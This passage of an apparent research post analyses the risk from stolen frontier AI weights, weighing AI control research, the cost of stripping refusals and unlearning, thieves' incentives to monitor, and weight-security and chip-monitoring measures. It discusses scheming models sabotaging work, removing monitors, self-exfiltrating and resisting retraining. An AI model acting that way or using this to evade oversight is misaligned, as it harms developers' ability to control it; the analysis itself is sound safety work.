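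Even a test like this gives only a lower limit on what a thief could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might draw out more than theirs did. Casper and colleagues write that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above the advertised level. A thief could also attach better software a year later, so the developer should keep testing its own copy after the theft.

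The results could help decide whom to warn. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing an open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models pose. The same comparison works for a theft. If the stolen model is no better than Kimi K3 at biology but much better at hacking, the most urgent warnings should go to the people who run important computer networks.

A finding that the model cannot do something dangerous, even after determined retraining, is especially valuable because it supports a safety argument that doesn't depend on who runs the model. But developers can no longer make this argument about hacking for their strongest models, which have already broken into real companies' systems.

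### The protections compared

The costs below come from open-weight models and small experiments, so they are only a rough guide to a stolen frontier model.

| Protection | Effort to remove | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Under $200 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023; public software now automates the work | Strong, with similar results on many open models and some closed ones |
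| Unlearning | Often dozens of steps of retraining | Strong for small and medium-sized models |
| Tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Fairly strong evidence that current methods fail; better ones may be possible |
| Filtered training data | Under $100 of computing for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, plus perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for data; looking up the information may avoid the need to retrain | Moderate, from several experiments that all used small models and mostly harmless stand-ins |
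| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | About 20 times the retraining needed for filtering alone at 1 billion parameters, but still only about 2 million tokens | Weak, from one set of experiments on medical text |
| Good aims, if the thief changes nothing | Not applicable, since the aims stay as they were | Moderate in familiar situations, weak in untested ones |
| Good aims, if the thief retrains the model | Unknown, but probably small for a thief who sets out to change them | Weak, mostly inferred from work on refusals |
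| Lack of a dangerous ability | Depends on how much the thief has to teach the model | Moderate if the developer tested the model after hostile retraining, otherwise weak |

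## Does control research still reduce risk if the weights are stolen?

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's monitoring and train away most of the protections in them, so control research may not be worth much until developers can keep their weights safe. Braun's *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, outlined in the first section, presents this doubt as a numbered argument, and most of its steps can now be checked against events since October 2024.

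### Braun's argument

In paraphrase, the premises are:

1. Control is meant for models that deliberately work against their developers.
2. Such models will probably be very capable, and could do significant harm if nothing held them back.
3. The institutions with the best hackers would therefore go to great expense to steal these models, or to steal enough know-how to build their own.
4. After such a theft, control work will not stop the models from causing significant harm.
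5. Developers are not on course to be able to stop these institutions in the coming years.

Braun concludes that control will be useful in that period only if at least one of five conditions holds.

The opening premise is a little narrow, because developers such as Anthropic also use control on models they believe are well behaved but can't be sure about. Monitors also catch ordinary recklessness, so control can be useful even if no model ever schemes.

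The break-ins of summer 2026 support the claim about danger. Nobody has shown that the models involved were scheming, so dangerous abilities seem to have appeared before any clear evidence of hostile aims.

Others had predicted theft by states before Braun did. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that trillions of dollars of American investment would not matter if China could steal the weights. So far there is better evidence of distillation than of state theft. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Just Security. But the culprits were companies, and opening fake accounts takes much less commitment than an intelligence operation.

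Security has not caught up since Braun wrote. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage says security is arguably already far behind what the technology's importance requires. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* found no leading company on track to stop theft by states by 2027, and expected companies to abandon some of their plans because strong security is costly. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, fit this prediction.

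The remaining premise is that control won't prevent harm from a stolen model. The developer can't monitor the thief's copy, but it might use its own monitored copies to build defences that limit what the stolen copy can do. The premises also omit the risk from the developer's own copies, which control still reduces after a theft.

### The five conditions in December 2026

Braun says control would be useful if models that scheme turned out to be too weak to interest a leading intelligence agency. This looks less likely than it did in 2024, because states already have reason to want the best models and would want a scheming model of similar ability just as much. A weaker model that misbehaves in some internal job might still not interest such an agency, but it would probably not cause the worst outcomes.

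Control research would also be useful if only developers able to withstand a top-priority attack built scheming models. By Anthropic's own account, no leading developer can do so today. A developer also can't easily meet this condition by waiting, because it may not know that its model is scheming.

A third possibility is that control research does little good now but prepares the field for a time when developers are more secure. This is plausible, since by 2026 Anthropic was running monitors, review queues and blocking classifiers every day, and a more secure developer could learn from its mistakes. Braun's *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025) adds that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot, which seems a reason to do the experiments first. However, the preparation is of no use if a catastrophe happens before developers become more secure.

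Braun's next condition is that a theft would do less total harm if the developer's own copies of the model did not also break out. This is nearly always true, since two sources of harm are usually worse than one. Braun notes that the argument is much weaker for models that could threaten humanity's existence.

The last condition is that the thieves would control the model well themselves and would not use it to cause significant harm. A state might control the model well, but it would probably also use it to cause significant harm. One commenter suggested that states would meet the condition, but another disagreed, pointing out that "misuse" depends on one's values. An intelligence agency that used a stolen model to break into foreign networks would consider this a proper use.

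Control therefore passes Braun's test, mainly because a second breakout would make matters worse. But the test shows only whether control is useful at all, and a researcher deciding what to work on also needs to know how useful it is.

### How much risk does control remove?

With shorter names, the sum from the first section is

total risk = *d* + *p* × *s*,

where *d* is the risk from the developer's copies, *p* is the chance of theft, and *s* is the risk that a theft would add.

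Suppose, for illustration, that control cuts *d* from 10% to 2%, that *s* is 20%, and that the chance of theft is 30%. Total risk then falls from 10% + 6% = 16% to 2% + 6% = 8%. Control has reduced the developer's own risk by 80% but total risk by only 50%.

| Chance of theft (*p*) | Total risk without control | Total risk with control | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% | 80% |
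| 30% | 16% | 8% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 18% | About 31% |
| 100% | 30% | 22% | About 27% |

Control removes the same eight percentage points of risk in every row, so a high chance of theft does not reduce its benefit. Control looks less impressive when theft is likely because the total risk is larger.

Control would reduce the total risk by less if every theft led to an irreversible catastrophe, because it would matter only when no theft happened. This explains Braun's reservation about existential harm. With a 30% chance of theft, the total risk would be 30% + 70% × 10% = 37% without control and 30% + 70% × 2% = 31.4% with it, a reduction of 5.6 percentage points instead of eight. With an 80% chance of theft, the reduction would be only 1.6 points.

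In this example, once control has brought *d* down to 2%, halving it again lowers the risk by one percentage point. Halving a 30% chance of theft lowers it by three points, and halving an 80% chance lowers it by eight. If reducing *d* and preventing theft were equally hard, the next researcher should work on security.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped found the field of AI control, replied to *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?* that security is plausibly more important than technical safety work done in advance, and that safety researchers probably underestimate it. But Greenblatt also thought security was probably harder to make progress on. In the same discussion, Braun suggested some projects that don't require a job at a developer, such as forecasting which models adversaries will want most, or building demonstrations to convince national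 security officials that AI will become a top target.

### The developer still needs honest work

Greenblatt's main objection is that control is for more than preventing escapes. Even if anyone could download a misaligned model, its developer would still want to get useful work from its own copies without sabotage. The developer would also want to stop the model from running unmonitored inside the company with full permissions, where it could gain much more power than an outside copy has.

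None of Braun's five conditions fully covers Greenblatt's point. The closest, about a second breakout, concerns only avoiding harm, while Greenblatt also has in mind the useful work a developer could get from the model. After a theft, a developer would urgently need better security, tools for defending other organisations, and alignment research. A scheming model might secretly do all of this work badly. If staff could not trust the results, they would have to do without their most capable model just when a rival had started using it.

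In a scenario Greenblatt describes, China steals the model and uses it heavily, while the American side continues to use its own copies under control. The two countries then agree to slow down and to take enough precautions to keep the model from escaping from either of them. China doesn't have to be good at control in any other respect. During the delay, the developer uses large amounts of AI labour to find an alignment method that is more reliable and takes fewer resources, or to build the case for closer cooperation.

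The plan requires the thief and the developer to cooperate, and both would have to believe that the model was dangerous. Each additional thief makes this harder, and Greenblatt agrees that theft by several parties would be much worse. But he also describes a less demanding case, in which the developer needs a lead but no treaty. In that case, control adds little overhead and AI progresses slowly enough for the developer to finish the most important work before adversaries can train much stronger models.

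Braun accepted part of this. He wrote that he had probably underestimated how much control it takes to get useful work out of a capable, scheming model. If so, a thief would need control too, or might find the model less worth stealing. Braun did not want to rely heavily on this.

### Other safety methods have the same problem

Greenblatt and another commenter also pointed out that the argument applies to any method with a "safety tax", not just control. A safety tax is money, computing power or time that the operator has to keep spending. Braun agreed and widened the post's title to include any research programme that depends on substantial work after training. His examples are interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) when an operator uses it for monitoring, and scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI).

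The objection doesn't seem to apply to alignment, since an aligned model keeps its good aims without any action by the operator. But one commenter argued that poor security would cause serious risk even if the model were aligned. A theft might quickly lead to a war fought with AI. It might also let a competitor catch up, which would push the developer to build stronger models that are less likely to be aligned.

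Using the invented figures, suppose that 12 of the 20 points in *s* come from what the thief does with the model and eight from what the model does on its own initiative. If the chance of theft is 30%, a developer that lowers *d* to 2% through control faces a total risk of 8%. If it reached the same 2% through alignment, and the stolen copy stayed aligned, the eight points would disappear and the total would be 2% + 30% × 12% = 5.6%. Most of that risk would still come from theft. If the thief's retraining undid the alignment, the total would return to 8%.

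A thief might find an aligned model more useful, too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how alignment work can go wrong, discusses a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment helps the person a model is aligned with to misuse it. A thief who retrained a model to serve them would benefit from the same techniques that make models reliable for honest customers.

Most safety work therefore relies on security. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk given with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, Nevo (2025) says that without good security, people can easily bypass safety measures. It would be odd to give up control research because it depends on security while continuing other work with the same weakness.

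### Open models and developers who take no precautions

Theft is only one way for a model to end up with a careless operator. Andrew Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) argues that nearly all control research assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take basic precautions. Dickson thinks states and leading companies will usually meet this assumption, even in an arms race, because they have the money and the motive. People who build agents from open-weight models may not meet it. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer instructed an early agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

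In August 2024, Dickson spent a week at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and found most of the researchers there much less worried about open models than about the leading companies' models. Their usual reason was that the companies would stay well ahead. If so, the companies would encounter the dangers first and could warn everyone before open models caught up.

Dickson doubts that this warning system would work. Companies might keep quiet, and researchers don't agree on what behaviour would count as a serious warning. Even if one company gave a warning, others could keep publishing weights, and a lag of less than a year leaves too little time to negotiate and pass global rules. The events of July 2026 support parts of both positions. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, and in the same month Moonshot released the weights of Kimi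 K3.

In a comment on the essay, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that Dickson had conflated how seriously researchers take the possibility of careless operators with whether their technical work is aimed at such operators. Shlegeris studies techniques that a developer could use to reduce misalignment risk while still getting enough value from its AI. He almost by definition assumes a developer who wants to reduce the risk, since nobody else would use the techniques. He added that he was not sure all developers would use good techniques.

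This is a fair defence of the research, but anyone who makes it also concedes Dickson's point about the research's scope. A safety plan that covers careless operators needs measures other than control.

Shlegeris also argues that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled models, even if others run misaligned models without safeguards. The safer models can defend against attacks from the others and compete with them for resources and in research. Control could therefore lower *s* as well as *d* in the sum above. If well-defended networks cut *s* from 20% to 15%, the total at a 30% chance of theft would fall from 8% to 6.5%.

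How well this works depends on the kind of attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests acting in advance only where waiting for the first serious warning would be too late. By that standard, criminal hacking with open models does not call for early action, because society can see the damage and respond, but a takeover by a superintelligent AI does. The defensive argument is also weak for biological weapons. A commenter on Dickson's essay observed that they are easy to attack with and hard to defend against, so defenders would need far more resources than attackers.

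Theft is also harder to defend against than open release in one way. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so defenders have the stronger model. A thief who has just stolen the best model has one as strong as theirs. The developer can still run many more copies than the thief, and will probably have a better model within months.

### Would a thief monitor the model?

Whether a thief would monitor a model that might sabotage them depends largely on the cost. Suppose that monitoring costs a share *c* of the value that the thief gets from the model. The model attempts sabotage with probability *a*, a successful attempt would cost the thief *L* (as a share of the same value), and the monitor prevents a fraction *k* of attempts. A thief who cares only about money should monitor if

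*k* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

The formula leaves out harm to anyone but the thief. With invented values of 80% for *k*, 10% for *a* and 5% for *c*, monitoring pays if sabotage would cost the thief more than 62.5% of the model's value. A gang that risks losing half of its earnings would not monitor the model. For a national research programme that could lose three times the model's value, monitoring would save 24% of the model's value and cost 5%.

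A state laboratory has the strongest reasons to monitor a stolen model. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, says Beijing may fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. Lohn adds that Beijing's need to control information makes it acutely aware of what designers can build into an AI system. Nobody can cut off a stolen copy, but a laboratory would have good reason to suspect hidden behaviour in a model it didn't train, and it could not expect the developer to help.

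Such a laboratory would probably also have the skills to use control methods. It could use one of its own older models as the trusted monitor, though this would use scarce chips. A laboratory under pressure to catch up might also assume that the developer had already solved the problem, or take a lack of trouble in the first few weeks as proof that the model was safe.

A criminal group usually plans only a few weeks ahead, so it has little reason to pay for audits for hidden aims, though it might check that the model isn't exposing the group's identity or stealing its money. It may also sell or leak the weights to even more careless people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A shortage of chips limits such groups less than it might seem because,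 as another commenter on Dickson's essay noted, generating instructions for a weapon takes only a trivial amount of inference.

A model that has exfiltrated itself has no human operator. It would not set up monitoring for people's benefit, and a scheming model would have removed any monitoring it found. It might still have some reason to check on other copies, particularly if it retrained them, because retraining can change a model's aims. But this monitoring would protect the model's own aims, whatever they were. One commenter on Braun's post speculated that future models might resist further training because it could change their aims.

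| | State laboratory | Criminal group | Self-exfiltrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to monitor | Strong, to protect its own research, networks and secrets | Weak, beyond protecting its money and identity | None on people's behalf; possibly to keep copies loyal |
| Skill | High | Low to moderate, mostly from public tools | Depends on the model's abilities |
| Main cost | Scarce chips and slower research | Lost profit | Computing power that it has to buy or steal |
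| Harm that monitoring would still allow | Spying, sabotage and attacks on other countries | Fraud, extortion, and sale of the weights | Anything that serves the model's aims |

These differences are a reason to improve security even if it can't yet stop a leading state. Braun's *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues more generally that the level of security matters below that standard too. A developer that keeps out criminals but not states still excludes the human thieves least likely to monitor the model.

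### Should developers publish their control methods?

If some thieves would use control, making it easy to use might help. One commenter on Braun's post expects hackers to steal safety methods along with the weights and to use them because, like the developer, they don't want to lose control of the model. The commenter advises publishing the techniques and code, and advertising the reasons for using them.

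The reasons for monitoring a model may matter more than the monitoring code. A state that can steal a closely guarded model can probably steal the monitoring software too, but it will only run the software if it believes the model might scheme. Another reply in the discussion agreed that this might not be clear to everyone. Evidence of a model sabotaging its own operator would be more persuasive than a general warning, particularly to a laboratory whose leaders assume American companies exaggerate the danger.

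Publishing control tools would also help legitimate users, such as companies that download open-weight models and smaller developers without control researchers. These users are probably the largest group to benefit, since many of them want a safe model and lack only the expertise.

The counterargument is the bad principal problem. A thief who controls the model well can rely on it more and so do more with it. In the invented example, suppose published methods led thieves to prevent half of the harm the model would do on its own initiative. This part of *s* would fall from eight points to four, and the total at a 30% chance of theft would fall from 8% to 6.8%. But if more reliable models also let thieves do more damage on purpose, raising that part of *s* from 12 points to 16, the benefit would vanish.

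Models learn from public text, so a misaligned model can also learn from published research what its monitors look for. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the general design, the code and the reasons for using it, while withholding details such as the current thresholds and the faults planted to test auditors. A newcomer would still learn how to build the system but would have to choose their own settings.

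On balance, publishing general control methods seems worthwhile, mainly because it would help honest operators. It could raise or lower the risk from thieves. The commenter who recommended publication also worried about reckless states and skilled individuals, and thought the spread of even well-controlled systems would become an existential danger once those systems could improve themselves without help.

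### How the terms affect one another

The calculations so far change one term at a time. In practice, a change in one is likely to affect the others.

Control can lower *p* directly, by stopping a model from exfiltrating itself, and indirectly, by letting the developer use powerful models for security work. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that discussions of weight security pay too little attention to the AI that developers will have by the time theft matters most, and that this AI could help in several ways besides hardening software, the usual suggestion. For example, a model could read every request for access to the weights, which no human team has time to do. A commenter on Braun's post likewise hoped that AI would write formal proofs that critical software is sound, making developers secure even against states.

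Control is relevant here because a scheming model doing this work unchecked could leave a security vulnerability for itself or a thief to exploit. If control cut the chance of theft in the example from 30% to 20%, as well as cutting *d*, the total risk would be 2% + 4% = 6%. Control would then have removed about 63% of the original risk instead of half.

Theft, in turn, can raise *d*. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety determines the chance of a disaster, and performance determines how well each competitor does against the others. A developer whose rival has just obtained the same model is tempted to move money from safety to performance. Greenblatt expects that with poor security it would be hard to pay any large safety tax,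 including the cost of slowing down, without substantial coordination or much more aggressive action by the US government.

If the developer cuts back its monitoring after a theft and *d* rises from 2% to 6%, the expected total rises from 8% to 70% × 2% + 30% × (6% + 20%) = 9.2%. Control methods that use few resources are therefore more valuable than their test results alone suggest, because a developer is more likely to keep using them under pressure. If monitoring takes 10% of a developer's computing power, a rival with equal computing power and no monitoring can do about 11% more work. If a chip shortage abroad left the rival with only a fifth of the developer's computing power, the developer could keep monitoring and still do four and a half times as much work, so it would be under less pressure to cut back.

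Success with control might also encourage developers to build riskier models. Braun raises this as a separate objection, and says that supporters of control must either accept this downside or argue that it is small. Greenblatt answers that the objection applies to other safety methods too, which is true but does not make the downside any smaller. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The same could happen with control, because much of the harm from a stolen copy would fall on people other than the developer.

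In the example, suppose a good control result persuades the developer to build a much stronger model than it otherwise would have. The model is more tempting to steal, so *p* rises from 30% to 40%, and more dangerous in a thief's hands, so *s* rises from 20% to 40%. Even if control keeps *d* at 2%, the total is 2% + 16% = 18%, more than the 16% the developer faced with the weaker model and no control.

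Better security could have a similar effect. In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan reasons that investing and racing become more attractive as fewer people can steal the results. Jordan also notes that this reasoning implies nobody should invest heavily while security is weak, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion. Companies may expect to earn their money before a theft matters, or they may not be thinking about theft at all. In either case, the link between security and racing is probably weaker than this reasoning suggests.

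The effect of control on risk thus depends partly on what the developer would have done without it. A developer that uses control on a model it was going to build anyway gets the full eight-point reduction in the example. If it builds a stronger model because control seems to make this safe, it should first estimate *p* and *s* for that model, since a control evaluation doesn't measure either one.

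## What could stop stolen weights from being run, or limit the harm?

A developer that builds a stronger model can try to lower the chance of theft and the harm that would follow. Before a theft, it can make the weights hard to copy, make copies useless on other machines, or delay training the model until its security improves. After a theft, it depends mostly on governments, the companies that own chips, and the organisations that a thief might attack.

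### Keeping the files inside

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights of its strongest models. The main ones limit outgoing data, require a second person to approve access, and keep networks separate.

A limit on outgoing data works because text takes up far less space than model weights. At about four bytes per token, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A developer could therefore set a tight limit on a group of servers without slowing its answers to customers.

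Anthropic's list gives no figures, so this example uses an invented limit of one megabyte per second on outbound data. Copying out two terabytes of weights would then take two million seconds, or about 23 days. If staff had a 10% chance each day of noticing the transfer, they would have a 91% chance of catching it before it finished. At 100 megabytes per second, the transfer would take under six hours, and their chance of catching it would be about 2%.

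A thief can shorten the 23-day transfer by compressing the weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites research on compressing weights aggressively to steal them. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer to about six days and the chance of catching it to 46%. A thief could also send pieces through several exits at once. Because Anthropic's models also run in other companies' clouds, the limit has to hold there too.

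Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone gets access to the weights. This stops a single bribed or hacked employee, unless the second person approves requests out of habit. It does less against an attacker who takes over software that already has access, because the servers that run the model have to read the weights continuously, without approval each time. Anthropic has therefore also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights.

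Separated networks make it harder for an intruder to get from an employee's laptop to the machines that hold the weights. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless staff permit an exception. Its systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid login. A thief with a stolen login would have to work from inside, where the limit on outgoing data applies.

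The controls are stronger together. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. If the slow transfer in the example depended on a stolen login to one of these accounts, the thief could copy only 3.6 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of the file, before having to get back in, and would need to do so more than 500 times.

All this takes staff away from other work. For the drive that began in April, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

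As long as these controls hold, only the developer can run the model, but Anthropic does not expect them to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

### Weights that open only on approved machines

Encrypting the weights on a disk is easy, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer can then read them from its memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to prevent this. It keeps its memory encrypted and blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it.

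The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server. Before a machine can run the model, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, the server sends the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

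Someone who copied only the encrypted files could not run them, and a data-centre employee could not easily read the weights from a working machine. The approved program can also include the developer's monitors, so a machine would have to run them to get the key. Protections around a model rarely travel with its weights, but these would, which would help when a partner hosts the model.

The weak points are the approved program, the list and the chip. An attacker could extract the weights through a flaw in the program, and an insider who can change the list could approve a program that writes them to a file. Attackers can also try a side channel, which means working out secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett thinks weights could be extracted this way, and expects it to be much easier for a dishonest developer than for an outsider.

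*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) sets out a field-wide agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Using trusted execution environments to protect weights, code and data ranked fourth for importance. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware that would guard the weights against theft or misuse, ranked eighth.

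Such a module could be a sealed box containing both the weights and the chips that use them. Its only connection to the outside would be a line too slow for anything but text, and opening the box would destroy the keys. An intruder with an administrator's password could change a software limit but could not speed up a physically slow line.

| Measure | Protects mainly against | Main cost | Maturity |
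|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Quick copying over the network | Slower transfers of large files for legitimate work | In use at Anthropic |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest or hacked employee | A wait for each request | In use at Anthropic |
| Separated networks | Intruders who start from a less sensitive system | Duplicate systems and less convenient research | In use at Anthropic |
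| Trusted execution environments | Theft from disks, and spying by the machine's owner or its other software | Some speed, harder debugging, and a new approval for every software change | On sale, including for AI chips, but with known kinds of attack |
| Secure weight module | The same threats, plus physical tampering | New hardware, which larger models could outgrow | Proposed; somebody still has to design and build it |

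Progress on hardware may be slow because it takes money and effort. The six priorities that the same experts thought most cost-effective include shared guidance and incident response plans, but neither of the hardware measures. Gekker and colleagues add that cost, integration and a lack of capacity can delay adoption even when a fix exists, and they want public funding for measures that no company can justify commercially.

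Protected hardware is the most promising way to stop a thief from running stolen weights, but it works only if the thief never gets an unencrypted copy. Training is hard to protect because researchers keep changing the code and saving many versions of the weights.

### Waiting until security is adequate

If a model is never trained, there are no weights to steal. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments wanting to contain a catastrophically dangerous model should prevent its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, while a few chips are enough to run it afterwards. Inspectors can find a cluster of 100,000 chips far more easily than they can find every group of ten.

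Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could greatly help to develop a model that would, or could be modified to do either. A model that behaves perfectly on its developer's servers can therefore still qualify. Barnett rates developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, so the start of training is the last point at which a developer can easily change its mind.

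Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

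Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing outside software with its own.

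Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time to train them further, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) ("Claude's owner delays training of next generation of AI") notes that smaller-scale research continues. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence of a real sacrifice than the dates of the pause.

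Six weeks is also short for this problem, because Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers. The delay will probably make theft harder for criminals and less determined states. A rule that made training wait for security against every state could delay it for years.

A long wait could let a less careful company take the lead. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week wait would use up roughly 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, and perhaps all of a small lead over an American rival. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

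Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead over China is big enough for reasonable precautions, but thinks it allows more of them than Amodei does. A commenter on the announcement defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping is a bad bet for a company that thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. The argument is weaker against a delay, because a delay may not change the order of the competitors.

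A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from theft by more than it increases the risk from a careless rival taking the lead. Using the previous section's invented figures, if a theft would add 20 points of risk, a delay that cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 20% removes two points. If a careless rival in the lead would add ten points, the delay is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of that outcome by less than 20 percentage points. A six-week delay might easily meet this condition, but a two-year delay by one company alone might not.

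If every leading developer had to meet the same security standard before training, none would fall behind the others by waiting. This would require coordination. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company can decide on by itself, from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to agree on something that outsiders can verify.

### Can anyone verify that a thief has deleted the weights?

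A state caught with a stolen model might agree to delete it, but nobody could check that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors can search only the drives they know about, and a hidden drive small enough to carry in a pocket can hold the whole model.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, even for the original developer. Training normally puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many checkpoints. A tamper-proof log could record the copies that the system made, but not a copy that someone extracted through a side channel. Monitoring the developer would not help if someone had taken the weights before the monitoring began.

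A thief is harder to check than a developer, because a developer has records and an ordinary business that regulators can inspect, while a thief has every reason to falsify records. Investigators can also learn little about other copies of the weights from finding one. If the police seize a server with the stolen weights on it, they stop that server from running the model, but they do not know whether the group sold the files a week earlier.

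Fast action can still be worthwhile. If only a few people have the weights, Barnett thinks authorities might prevent further spread. That would reduce the number of unmonitored copies and perhaps keep them away from the most reckless users. Fast action can't make the developer the only operator again, because nobody would know whether it had succeeded.

### Government monitoring of inference

A government that can't recover the files could try to stop people from running them. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons or automating AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models.

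For the second approach, inspectors might record a sample of requests and outputs from a data centre, run the same requests on the approved weights, and compare the results. Large differences would suggest that the machines were running something else. The inspectors would also have to check that the records covered all the work the chips had done, because otherwise the owner could run a stolen model off the record.

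Either approach requires several things to be in place first:

- Governments have to find the chips, including smuggled ones that appear in no records.
- Owners have to move every cluster that could run the model into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- The monitoring has to withstand tampering by the owner, which may itself be a state.
- Somebody has to track new chips from the factory, so that they go only to monitored sites.

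The second requirement is the hardest, because a cluster of a few chips is enough to run the model. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would monitor large clusters and let people keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, the plan would have to cover small clusters too, and Barnett thinks containment might then be prohibitively difficult. Chip-monitoring techniques must also advance beyond prototypes before they could resist a state.

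States would be reluctant to let rivals inspect military data centres. States that did not trust the monitoring could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm this, but they would also lose all legitimate uses of those chips. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, server racks are much easier to hide than missile silos, and many businesses need them for ordinary work.

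After a theft, monitoring all inference would come closest to making the developer the only operator again, because nobody else could run the stolen weights. Partial monitoring would only reduce harm, since a thief would use the chips that inspectors had missed.

A model that had escaped and could pay for its own computers would be harder still to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. These would do enormous damage and might fail anyway because some data centres have shielding.

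### Limits on chips and rented computing power

Limiting a thief's computing power restricts how many copies of the model the thief can run and how fast, so how much it helps depends on what the thief wants to do. It does not require inspectors to know which model is running.

Suppose that a model takes up two terabytes and that each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Ten chips would hold the weights, and 16 would leave room for the calculations. A criminal group could buy or rent that many, and would need fewer if it compressed the model. DeepSeek's reported supply of 16,000 Huawei chips would be enough for 1,000 copies if each chip had the same amount of memory. Those copies could each work on several tasks at once, which could support a serious hacking campaign.

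A thief without chips could rent them. Cloud companies can ask customers to prove who they are, refuse suspicious ones and cut off an account after a warning. Recognising the stolen model is harder. They could compare uploaded files with a fingerprint of the stolen weights, but a little fine-tuning would change the fingerprint. Trusted execution environments, which protect a developer's weights from the cloud company, would also hide a thief's copy from it.

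Barnett nevertheless recommends that governments promote renting chips to small buyers over selling to them directly. The chips then stay in a few large data centres, where governments can find them. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in such data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and Barnett thinks their spread might be effectively irreversible.

Barnett proposes that the next generation of chips include a mechanism that stops a chip from working unless it can prove where it is. The mechanism would have to be permanently on and tamper-resistant. It would make smuggled chips less useful but would not affect chips people already own. Amodei supports three bills in the US Congress as part of the effort to restrain China. Mowshowitz lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

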